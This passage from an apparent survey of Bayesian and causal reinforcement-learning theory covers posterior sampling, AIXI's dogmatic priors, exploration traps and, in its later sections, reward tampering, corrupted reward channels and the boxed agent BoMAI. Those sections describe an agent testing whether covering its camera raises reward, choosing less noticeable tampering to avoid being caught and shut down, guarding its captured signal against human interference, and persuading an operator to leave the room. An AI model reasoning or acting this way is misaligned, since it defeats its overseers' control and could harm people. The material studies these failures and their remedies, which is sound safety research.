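One common method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from any graph and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow. Provided it proposes each change as often as the reverse change, it moves from G to G′ with probability

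min(1, P(G′) × P(D | G′) / (P(G) × P(D | G)))

The method uses only the ratio, so the agent never needs to compute the sum over all graphs. In the long run, the method visits each graph in proportion to its posterior probability, and the agent can average its forecasts over the graphs visited. This may take a very long time if well-fitting graphs are many changes apart.

Keeping one belief per arrow takes less computation. Gonzalez-Soto, Feliciano-Avelino and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning*, describe an agent that draws a graph by tossing a weighted coin for each possible arrow, intervenes, and adjusts the weights according to how well the graph explains the result. But separate coins can't represent the belief that either X causes Y or Y causes X, but not both. With a weight of 0.5 on each direction, a quarter of the draws would contain both arrows. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues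 avoid this by having an expert order the variables in advance, which settles the direction of every arrow.

In a test, the agent faced a simulated doctor's problem with four variables: disease, treatment, reaction and survival. It could intervene only on the treatment. Over ten runs of 50 rounds, it learned the link from treatment to reaction most easily. Choosing treatments at random was best for learning the causal graph, while quickly reducing exploration earned the most reward. The policy that earned the most did about as well as Q-learning, a standard method that learns no causal graph, so learning the graph added little reward on this small problem.

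### Acting on one graph at a time

Even with a manageable set of graphs, planning with an average over them takes a lot of computation. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) note that the computation needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that the agent must do it before it has any evidence that its prior is sound. They prefer *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper on testing two drugs. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true.

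In the lights example, a sampling agent at even odds forces X half the time, including on its last step, where forcing loses 0.1 on average. In exchange, it never gives up on a hypothesis completely, and after one failure it still forces X about one time in six.

*Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2023) applies the method to an agent that knows part of its causal graph. For example, a doctor may be able to name some of the links between a patient's vital signs but not all of them. The algorithm, C-PSRL, takes the known arrows and a limit on the number of causes per variable, and considers every graph that fits both. Before each episode, it draws a graph, then draws the probabilities for that graph, and finds the best policy for the resulting model. It follows that policy for the whole episode, then updates its beliefs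 about the graph and the probabilities. All arrows run from one time step to the next, so the algorithm never has to decide which way an arrow points.

Their main theorem limits the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after K episodes is at most

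(H^(5/2) × N^(1+Z/2) × d_Y + √(H × 2^(d_X − η))) × √K

H is the number of steps in an episode, N is the number of values each variable can take, and Z is the maximum number of causes a variable can have. The agent predicts d_Y variables from d_X state and action variables, and knows at least η causes of each predicted variable. The first term is the regret from learning the probabilities, and the second is the regret from learning the graph. Knowing one more cause of every predicted variable divides the second term by √2. Since total regret grows with √K, regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

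The theorem shows how regret scales but is little help in estimating its size. Mutti and colleagues ran an experiment in which nine variables predicted six others. Each variable had two possible values and at most five causes, two of them known, and the agent ran for 500 episodes of 100 steps. For these values, the first term is about 6.8 million and the second about 113. The whole expression comes to roughly 150 million, although regret in this setup can't exceed 50,000.

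The experiments are better evidence that partial knowledge helps. On those randomly generated problems, C-PSRL had much lower regret than posterior sampling with no graph, and its regret was close to that of a version that knew the full graph. In a simulated taxi task on a three-by-three grid, both C-PSRL and the version with no graph eventually found a good policy. On a five-by-five grid, only C-PSRL had found one after 400 episodes.

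C-PSRL also learns about the causal graph. If leaving out any true arrow would reduce the agent's reward enough, then after enough episodes a graph picked at random from those it has drawn will, with high probability, contain every true arrow. It may also contain false arrows. These do little harm because the agent can learn to ignore the extra inputs, so removing them would improve its reward little. The method also assumes that the agent can plan perfectly for any graph it draws, which is intractable in general.

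### Why the agent should not learn from its own choice

A sampling agent should not treat its own actions as evidence about its environment, even though they depend on its beliefs. Ortega and Braun showed why in an earlier paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008). They assume that the designer has an expert policy for each possible environment, and look for the single agent that stays closest, on average, to the right expert. Their first solution is an agent that updates its beliefs on both its actions and its observations.

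In the lights example, the expert for X→Y forces X on every step, because the gain of 0.4 exceeds the penalty of 0.3, and the expert for Y→X never forces X. Suppose the agent happens to draw X→Y and forces X. If it counts its own action as evidence, it reasons that only the X→Y expert would have forced X, and its belief in X→Y jumps from 0.5 to 1 before it has looked at the red light.

Ortega and Braun fix this by treating past actions as interventions. Under the resulting *Bayesian control rule*, the agent draws an expert according to its current beliefs, takes the action that expert recommends, and updates only on what the environment returns, as with any Bayes mixture. In a test with ten slot-machine levers, the rule eventually did as well as Gittins indices, the exact solution for problems of this type, but earned less in the early steps. The indices took several hours to compute in advance.

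They also prove that the rule converges to the right expert under certain conditions. One is that if two hypotheses agree on everything the right expert would ever see, their experts must behave alike. The lights example violates this condition. If Y→X is true, its expert leaves the switch alone and never sees evidence against X→Y, yet the X→Y expert would force X. The sampling agent still converges, because any remaining belief in X→Y eventually makes it force X again, and the results count against that belief on average. These tests become rarer as the belief shrinks.

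The philosopher David Lewis had defended the same separation of choice and evidence in *Causal decision theory* (1981). Lewis's agent considers a set of *dependency hypotheses*, each a full account of how the things it cares about depend, or don't depend, on what it does now. The agent should choose the action A with the highest value of

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

where K runs over the hypotheses and V is the value the agent expects if it does A and K is true. With X→Y and Y→X as the hypotheses, this gives the forecast of 0.7. Lewis regarded the rival versions of causal decision theory as sharing this basic idea.

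Evidential decision theory replaces P(K) with P(K | A). A careful evidential agent isn't misled by the raw correlation between the lights, because it conditions on "I force X" and not on "X is on". If its choice is independent of the wiring, it also gives the red light a probability of 0.7. The theories disagree when the choice is evidence about the environment, as in the kitten example. Suppose that, in past records, 80% of agents with the same design that forced X had a box wired X→Y. An evidential agent then expects the red light with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if it forces X. That is a gain of 0.32, which exceeds the 0.3 it gives up by forcing X, so it does. An agent following Lewis's rule keeps its estimate at 0.7 and declines, unless it had already revised its belief about the wiring on noticing what kind of agent it is. Lewis called the evidential policy "managing the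 news", since forcing X would bring good news about the wiring without changing it.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, with a choice between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. If the agent takes Bet 1, P is false and the agent loses $1. If the agent takes Bet 2, P is true and the agent wins $1. But the past is not an effect of the choice, so a causal agent gives P the same probability whichever bet it considers, and therefore values Bet 1 exactly $9 more than Bet 2. An agent that plans with do(π) and a fixed prior over environments would choose Bet 1 too.

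## An agent whose prior keeps it from experimenting

The agent with two buttons could test button A and go back to B if the test went badly. Some tests can't be undone, and an agent that gives enough weight to the possibility of disaster will never run them.

Suppose a controller runs a water pump. The present setting yields a reward of 0.5 a day. Another setting might yield 1 a day, but the controller assigns probability p to an environment in which any change of setting ruins the pump, permanently reducing the reward to 0. Each day's delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth (a *discount factor* of 0.9), so a reward of 1 every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Keeping the present setting is worth 5 and changing it has an expected value of 10(1 − p), so the controller keeps the present setting whenever p is above 0.5.

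Let p be 0.6. In both environments, the controller receives 0.5 a day for as long as it leaves the setting alone, so p is still 0.6 after ten years. If the change is harmless, the controller forgoes half the available reward and can never learn this from its own record. More time made a test worthwhile in the button example, but here a higher discount factor multiplies the value of both options equally, so the threshold stays at 0.5. The controller would switch only if it expected less than 0.4 a day from the present setting.

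This reasoning is valid. Engineers with good evidence that p = 0.6 would also leave the pump alone. A problem arises when p reflects only the choice of prior.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed that a prior can keep an agent like AIXI in almost any behaviour in this way. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and that the discount weights of all future steps add up to a finite number. They also rescale values to lie between 0 and 1, so the pump's values of 5 and 10(1 − p) become 0.5 and 1 − p.

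Their theorem applies to any computable policy π, any mixture ξ that gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, and any ε > 0. For each choice of these three, there is another such mixture, ξ′, under which the next action of π is the only optimal action whenever the agent has followed π so far and the future value of π under ξ is above ε.

To build ξ′, they define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as ξ, with the same probabilities, while the agent follows π. From the first departure onwards, ν pays 0 for ever. Then

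ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

These weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows. ν has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and ξ has ε/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict its percepts equally well, so Bayesian updating never shifts weight between them. The expected value of following π is therefore the same as it would be under ξ alone, which is more than ε. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, ν has 91% of the weight, and the agent keeps following π unless the expected value of doing so falls to 0.1 or below.

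Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a *dogmatic prior*. It gives every environment in the class positive weight, but it can still keep the agent on a poor policy. For example, when the task is to predict the next bit of a sequence, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

*Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* asks whether a well-chosen "curriculum" could make up for a poor choice of universal machine. If the prior is dogmatic, a teacher who controls only the percepts cannot get the agent to depart from π without making π itself look nearly worthless, because the theorem covers every history in which the agent has followed π, whatever the percepts were. The teacher's other option is to force a departure. Any reward that follows would refute ν, but not a similar environment that punishes only departures made after the lesson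 is over.

Leike and Hutter concede that the universal machine behind such a prior is unnatural. They prove that bad priors exist but leave open how likely a designer is to choose one by accident. One proposal for excluding them is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other using a short extra program. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the prior's machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the standard one. Apart from a fixed overhead, the standard machine needs little more than a description of π and ε to imitate the prior's machine, and that description is short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing". The rule can therefore admit dogmatic priors built on simple policies. It also presupposes an agreed standard machine, and Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one without such a reference point failed.

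### Scores that depend on the prior

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues present this score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. The score is the agent's value under the weighted mixture of environments. AIXI maximises that value, so no agent can score higher, but this result no longer holds if AIXI's prior differs from the one the examiner uses to weight the environments. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score under the examiner's prior.

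The examiner can also choose a prior that makes AIXI score badly. Suppose AIXI keeps its original prior, and the examiner puts 99% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Under another prior, doing nothing scores very close to the highest possible score. Comparing two agents by this measure therefore requires an agreed universal machine, and nobody has found a principled way to choose one.

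A similar construction explains why every policy π is Pareto-optimal in AIXI's class of environments. Any other policy first chooses a different action from π after some history. The class contains an environment that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would choose next, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it cannot Pareto-dominate π. This environment needs only finitely many states, so restricting the class to small, simple environments does not remove the problem.

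### Three ways to make the agent explore

Under a different standard, the agent only has to act well eventually. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to shrink to zero with probability one. Optimality in mean requires the expected gap to shrink to zero, and the weak version requires this of the gap averaged over time. A Bayes-optimal agent generally meets none of these requirements, but several agents with added exploration meet at least one.

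*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends posterior sampling beyond simple problems. Its agent samples an environment and acts as if it were the true one for an *effective horizon*, a period long enough to hold nearly all of the discount weight. For the pump, 22 days hold 90% of the weight, and the required share rises towards 100% over time. The periods have to be long because some policies yield reward only after many steps.

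This agent is provably asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, whatever the prior. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning what its best policy yields. If a false environment predicts a better outcome, the agent eventually tests that prediction and finds it wrong. The theorem gives no rate, though, and under a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, at most about one draw in a hundred would lead the agent away from π.

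An *optimistic* agent instead acts as if it were in the most favourable environment its evidence still allows. It would change the pump's setting on the first day even if p were 0.99. Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal, but the result covers a more restricted set of environments.

A *knowledge-seeking* agent explores to change its own beliefs. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, switches to gathering information whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain that this exploration dies away because a suitable prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much the agent can learn. In the pump example, changing the setting once would settle the question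 and yield 0.97 bits of information, which a knowledge-seeking agent would value equally whether the result was good or bad.

The details of the exploration rule matter. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared such agents in small gridworlds. They found that agents that sought surprise could become fixated on a source of random noise, while agents that sought information about their environment did not. Occasional random actions are also not enough. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that experiments at random with probability 1/t at step t may miss effects that appear only at very rare moments.

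BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof they relied on covers only agents that never randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) described Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore when the expected information gain is higher. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded.

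All of this exploration costs reward on average. For the pump at p = 0.6, with a new draw every 22 days for the sampling agent, the values are:

| Agent | Change ruins the pump | Change is harmless | Value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal (never changes) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Optimistic (changes on day one) | 0.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.87 | 7.13 | 4.57 |

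The difference can be much larger. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a safe lever pays slightly less than 1, one unknown lever among many others pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. If there are 100 other levers and the safe one pays 0.95, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the safe lever and loses 5 points over 100 steps, while Thompson sampling tries the others to find the best one and loses about 50.

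### Traps

In the table's first column, the optimistic agent ruins the pump on day one and earns nothing afterwards. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy can earn anything from a ruined pump. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them in case they hide something valuable. Their proof that the sampling agent's average regret per step shrinks to zero assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In their definition, an agent that has followed the worst possible policy must be able to regain almost all of the lost value by switching to the best one. With a constant discount factor, this is a very strong condition, because recovery has to become faster over time.

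Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this warning. They assume that the true environment offers no way of getting near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either bring about any given event or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated". The same holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, except that it may keep having opportunities for destruction, at an ever lower frequency.

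The proof mirrors the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 999 times without benefit. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the thousandth try. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this one forever, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies to the next try. It therefore keeps trying every course of action, including the dangerous ones. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

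The theorem holds in the limit of infinite time, so it does not show how soon the disaster comes. It also depends on a guarantee that covers every computable environment. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Leike and Hutter note that under this assumption a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly optimal even with a dogmatic prior, provided its horizon grows without bound. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms designed for worlds without permanent harm may fail catastrophically in the real one.

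Given their theorem, they consider it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring, and they give an example. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never starts paying. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has a rescaled value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again and misses the rewards if they start at, say, step 150.

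They also ran the exploring agents in a ten-by-ten gridworld where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into traps, and they earned less than an agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were. The comparison did not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it does not show whether such an agent would have been cautious enough to avoid the traps.

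*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) deliberately uses the fear of deviation. An agent that considers every conceivable environment can never rule out that a new event will bring the lowest possible reward forever, and the paper treats this as key to safety. The dogmatic prior uses the same kind of hypothesis but gives it so much weight that it outweighs almost any prospect of improvement.

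### What an agent expects when its predictions run out

How strongly an agent avoids such risks also depends on the value it assigns to its interaction ending. AIXI's class includes programs that may stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than one. The missing probability is usually read as the chance that the agent dies and collects no further reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare this reading with their own, which treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Under their reading, the agent can respond by assuming the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow.

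If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so both readings give the same values. The standard AIXI agent is therefore already pessimistic wherever its hypotheses make no prediction.

The two readings can lead an agent with the same prior and evidence to different choices when no reward is zero. Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the worst the agent can expect afterwards is a reward of 1 per step, so action 2 is worth 4/3. The agent therefore takes action 1 on the first reading and action 2 on the second.

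Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They add that treating it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Interpreting it as death also makes the agent's behaviour depend on where the designer sets the zero point of reward. Earlier work they cite found that an agent whose rewards are all negative may seek death, because death counts as zero reward, which is higher than any reward it could earn.

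## A reward signal with two explanations

The pump controller never ran its test because it would have lost everything if the result was bad. In other cases the agent loses almost nothing by running a test and has good reason to run it, but the designer would much rather it didn't. One such test is about what produces the agent's reward. An agent that learns from rewards has to work this out, and two different explanations can fit everything it has seen.

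Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this ambiguity gives a capable agent a reason to take over its own reward signal. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a simple case in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

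In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box, which represents a fact about the world. In the *proximal* model, the reward is whatever number reaches the camera. Nothing has yet come between the box and the camera, so every past reward has matched both numbers. Past rewards therefore leave the prior odds between the two models unchanged, just as watching the green and red lights did for the two directions of the wiring.

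If the agent holds up a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera, the distal model predicts a reward equal to the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The proximal model is correct, because the agent's program takes its reward from the camera. An agent that tries this will receive a reward of 1, drop the distal model, and from then on try to maximise the number its camera reads.

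The argument depends on several conditions, which Cohen and Hutter consider plausible. The agent must model how its actions affect its rewards. It must have no strong innate convictions about "minor" details of the world, so that it takes both models seriously. It must be rational enough to test the two models when doing so risks little reward. It must be able to intervene in its own feedback, as it can here with a piece of paper.

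### How little credence the test needs

Suppose the agent has 100 steps left. On each step of honest work, the box shows 0.6. If the agent holds up the paper, it does no work and the box shows 0. Under the proximal model, the agent can hold up the paper on every step and collect 100, which is 40 more than the 60 it would collect from honest work. Under the distal model, the first attempt earns nothing, so the agent loses 0.6 and goes back to work.

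If p is the agent's credence in the proximal model, the test is worthwhile when

40 × p > 0.6 × (1 − p)

which holds for any p above about 1.5%. At p = 5%, for example, testing has an expected total of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 59.4 = 61.4, against 60 for honest work. The agent can be nearly certain that its reward comes from the box and still have reason to check.

The required credence depends heavily on how long the agent has to use the result:

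| Steps left | Gain if the proximal model is true | Loss if the distal model is true | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 13% |
| 100 | 40 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.15% |

The same incentive to experiment made button A worth pressing, but here it hurts the designer. The agent does no work while the paper is up, so the box shows 0.

The test may lose the agent more reward than this, because people may be watching and may switch off an agent that they catch covering its camera. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first attempt leads to a permanent shutdown, after which the agent earns nothing. Testing is then worth 90.1 under the proximal model and 53.5 under the distal model, so the agent needs a credence of about 18% in the proximal model for the test to be worthwhile. If the chance of shutdown is above about 40%, the test isn't worthwhile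 at any credence.

Supervision can therefore deter the test only if the agent expects to be caught. An agent with many options can look for a less noticeable test, such as briefly smudging the lens. It may not need to run a test at all. If glare once makes a 0.6 look like a 0.8, the two models predict different rewards for that step, and the agent learns which is right without giving anything up or doing anything wrong.

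### What follows from a captured signal

The designer also cannot settle the matter by changing the equipment. Suppose the reward reaches the agent's program by a cable from the box, and the camera plays no part. Holding up paper now has no effect on the reward, so the agent drops its hypothesis about the camera, but it can form the same hypothesis about the cable. Because every reward the agent has received came through some channel, no observation can count against a model in which the reward is whatever comes out of that channel.

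Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to distinguish a message from what it refers to. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and nothing it observes can refute this.

An agent that covers its camera and does nothing else would be useless but fairly harmless. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced agent to go further, because it could still lose the signal it has captured. Suppose the paper is over the camera, and after each step there is a 1% chance that someone takes it down and leaves the agent with no reward from then on. The agent can expect a total reward of 63.4 over 100 steps. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises this to 95.2, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to 99.5. Each further reduction brings a smaller gain, but the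 gain never reaches zero. Taking precautions doesn't reduce the agent's reward either, since its reward no longer depends on how it spends its time.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would never stop trying to make the camera more secure against asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, and that more energy could always help. People would then be competing with it for all the usable energy on Earth. This last step also assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in direct competition. An agent with a long horizon could have reason to cover its camera even if both assumptions were false.

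Here the agent tampers with the information that determines its reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a remedy in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, which is to have the agent judge futures by its present reward function. This removes the incentive to alter the reward function but not the incentive to feed it false information.

### Rewards as evidence of a hidden true reward

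An agent that maximises the reward it receives is right, by its own standard, to cover the camera. A designer might therefore try to build an agent that treats rewards only as evidence of a true reward it never sees. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* whether such an agent can learn the true reward.

They extend the Markov decision process so that each state s has a true reward R(s) and a corruption function C, which may differ from state to state. The agent observes only

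observed reward in s = C(R(s))

where C leaves the reward alone in ordinary states and changes it in corrupt ones. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. The boat that circles for points in CoastRunners fits the same description, with a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. So does a system that misreads its supervisor's behaviour as approval. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, counted in true rather than observed reward.

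The first result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, and rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted to keep every observed reward the same. For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.6 a step for baking in the kitchen and 1 a step for standing in the shower. In one world, the true rewards are 0.6 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower. In the mirror world, they are 0.4 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower.

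The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it bakes for all 100 steps, its regret is 0 in the first world and 60 in the mirror world. If it stands in the shower instead, the regrets are reversed. The two regrets always add up to 60, so the best it can guarantee is a regret of 30 in each world, which it achieves by dividing its time equally between baking and the shower.

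The agent could test the distal and proximal models against each other by covering the box, because they predicted different rewards. But the robot's two worlds give the same rewards whatever it does, so no test can tell them apart. The difference matters only to an agent that cares about something other than the rewards it observes. In the terminology of mixtures, the two worlds are a single environment with two possible true utilities.

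Everitt and colleagues regard this theorem as unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. They then add assumptions that should make learning much easier:

- The designer has made some states safe from corruption, and at most q of the other, "risky" states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay where it is.
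- High rewards are common. For instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least one half.

Everitt and colleagues consider two Bayesian agents. One maximises expected observed reward. The other, the "CR agent", maximises expected true reward under its beliefs, so it avoids a state that it believes is probably corrupt. They show that, even under these assumptions, there are classes of worlds in which both agents have a long-run regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. This regret is 0.83 with six risky states and 0.99 with a hundred.

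The first agent fails because it goes wherever the observed reward is highest, corrupt or not. The CR agent visits every state, then settles on the one with the highest expected true reward, given its prior. It fails because the class also contains a world with the same observed rewards in which this state is really the worst and the state that looked worst is really the best. Only two states need to be corrupt for this. If the agent is in that world, it can't tell, so it stays in the worst state for good.

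The result requires the agent to end up with a single favourite state in at least one world, which happens under almost all priors. It also concerns the worst world in the class, to which the agent may give very little weight. Averaged over its prior, the CR agent does as well as any agent could with the same data. Its performance in practice depends on whether that prior is good, which its observations don't help it determine.

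### Feedback about somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state exaggerates its reward, the agent has no other source of information about that reward. They propose *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can also receive information about the reward of another.

Several existing methods have this feature. An agent that watches a supervisor learns something about the states the supervisor chooses to bring about, and an agent that reads stories learns about situations far from its own. In some versions of reinforcement learning, a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of a situation it isn't in.

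An example with two states can be pictured as two rooms, a hall and a study. Each room has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the hall and 1 in the study. It can rule out only the possibility that the hall is worth 1 and the study 0, because then both observations would be false. Three possibilities remain. In each room, a decoupled agent receives reports on both rooms, and both times they give 0 for the hall and 1 for the study. If either true reward were different, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards.

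The general theorem gives two ways of learning the reward of a state. The agent can observe it from a state known to be safe, or observe it from more than 2q states and take a majority vote. With q = 2, for example, five states are enough, because at least three of them must give the true value. If the agent can use one of these methods for every state, and can get from any state to any other, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. The CR agent's regret per step then shrinks to zero.

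The time limit in the proof is very long because the proof has the agent wander at random. With ten states, four actions and an average of at most two steps between any two states, the limit is about two million steps. If the average can be up to ten steps, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. An agent that planned its route would normally need far fewer steps.

A more serious limitation is that the corruption must depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor. But if a supervisor systematically misjudges one kind of situation, every report on that situation will be wrong in the same way, and so will the majority vote. Everitt and colleagues suggest treating such errors under different assumptions. One alternative is for the agent to choose at random among many states with high observed reward instead of always seeking the highest. If two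 of 100 such states are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one only 2% of the time.

Decoupled feedback also leaves the first agent's goal unchanged. An agent that maximises the reward it observes can use the extra reports to learn that its camera is covered, but it has no reason to uncover the camera. And the theorem assumes that most reports give the true reward. It doesn't apply to an agent that still suspects the reports themselves were what people wanted.

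### Could the prior favour the distal model?

The prior might settle the question in the designer's favour even if observations can't. In the 100-step example, the agent leaves its camera alone if the distal model starts with more than about 67 times the weight of the proximal one. A simplicity prior gives those odds if the proximal model's program is a little over six bits longer than the distal model's. But the required odds grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the difference must be over nine bits for a thousand steps and over nineteen for a million.

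Simplicity is unlikely to provide this advantage by itself. The agent already has to model both the box and the camera to predict what the camera will record, so either model of the reward needs only a short addition to its program. There is also a proximal model for every link in the chain, including the lens, the cable and the memory, and the prior has to disfavour them all. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that a prior can make an agent stick to almost any policy, so a suitable prior exists, but it is hard to specify one without ruining the agent's ability to learn everything else.

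Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, attempt this with an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can open the door at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and each remaining step gets a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.

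The room is supposed to make outside influence useless to the agent. By the time the operator can do anything in the outside world, the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. In the causal graph, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to a reward the agent is trying to maximize.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The operator's reward is stored in a memory cell on the computer, and the agent might be uncertain whether the reward that counts is the one given or the one stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past perfectly. Under the second model, the agent could gain by persuading the operator to leave the room and then start a process that would eventually change the stored number. They conclude that a causal graph with good properties does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent plans with its own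 model of the world.

They close the gap with a prior that penalises memory use. Each world-model in the agent's class is a program that must produce the observations and rewards during an episode using only ℓ cells of memory, but has unlimited memory between episodes. A model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so with β = 1/1000 each additional cell divides the weight by a thousand.

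A model of the room alone can pause its simulation of the outside world during the episode and update it afterwards. A model in which the rewards depend on what the operator does later must output those rewards before the episode ends, so it has to use the small memory to compute the later events. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect this second model to need more memory cells. They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in that episode can't affect through the outside world.

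Two other features keep BoMAI from running the kind of test described above. At the start of each episode, it finds the single most probable world-model and plans with that model alone. A mixture agent with 100 steps left may act on a proximal model with a weight of 1.5%, but such a model affects BoMAI's planning only if it is the most probable. BoMAI also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who chooses all the actions for some episodes. The probability that the mentor controls an episode is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1.

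### What the boxed agent guarantees

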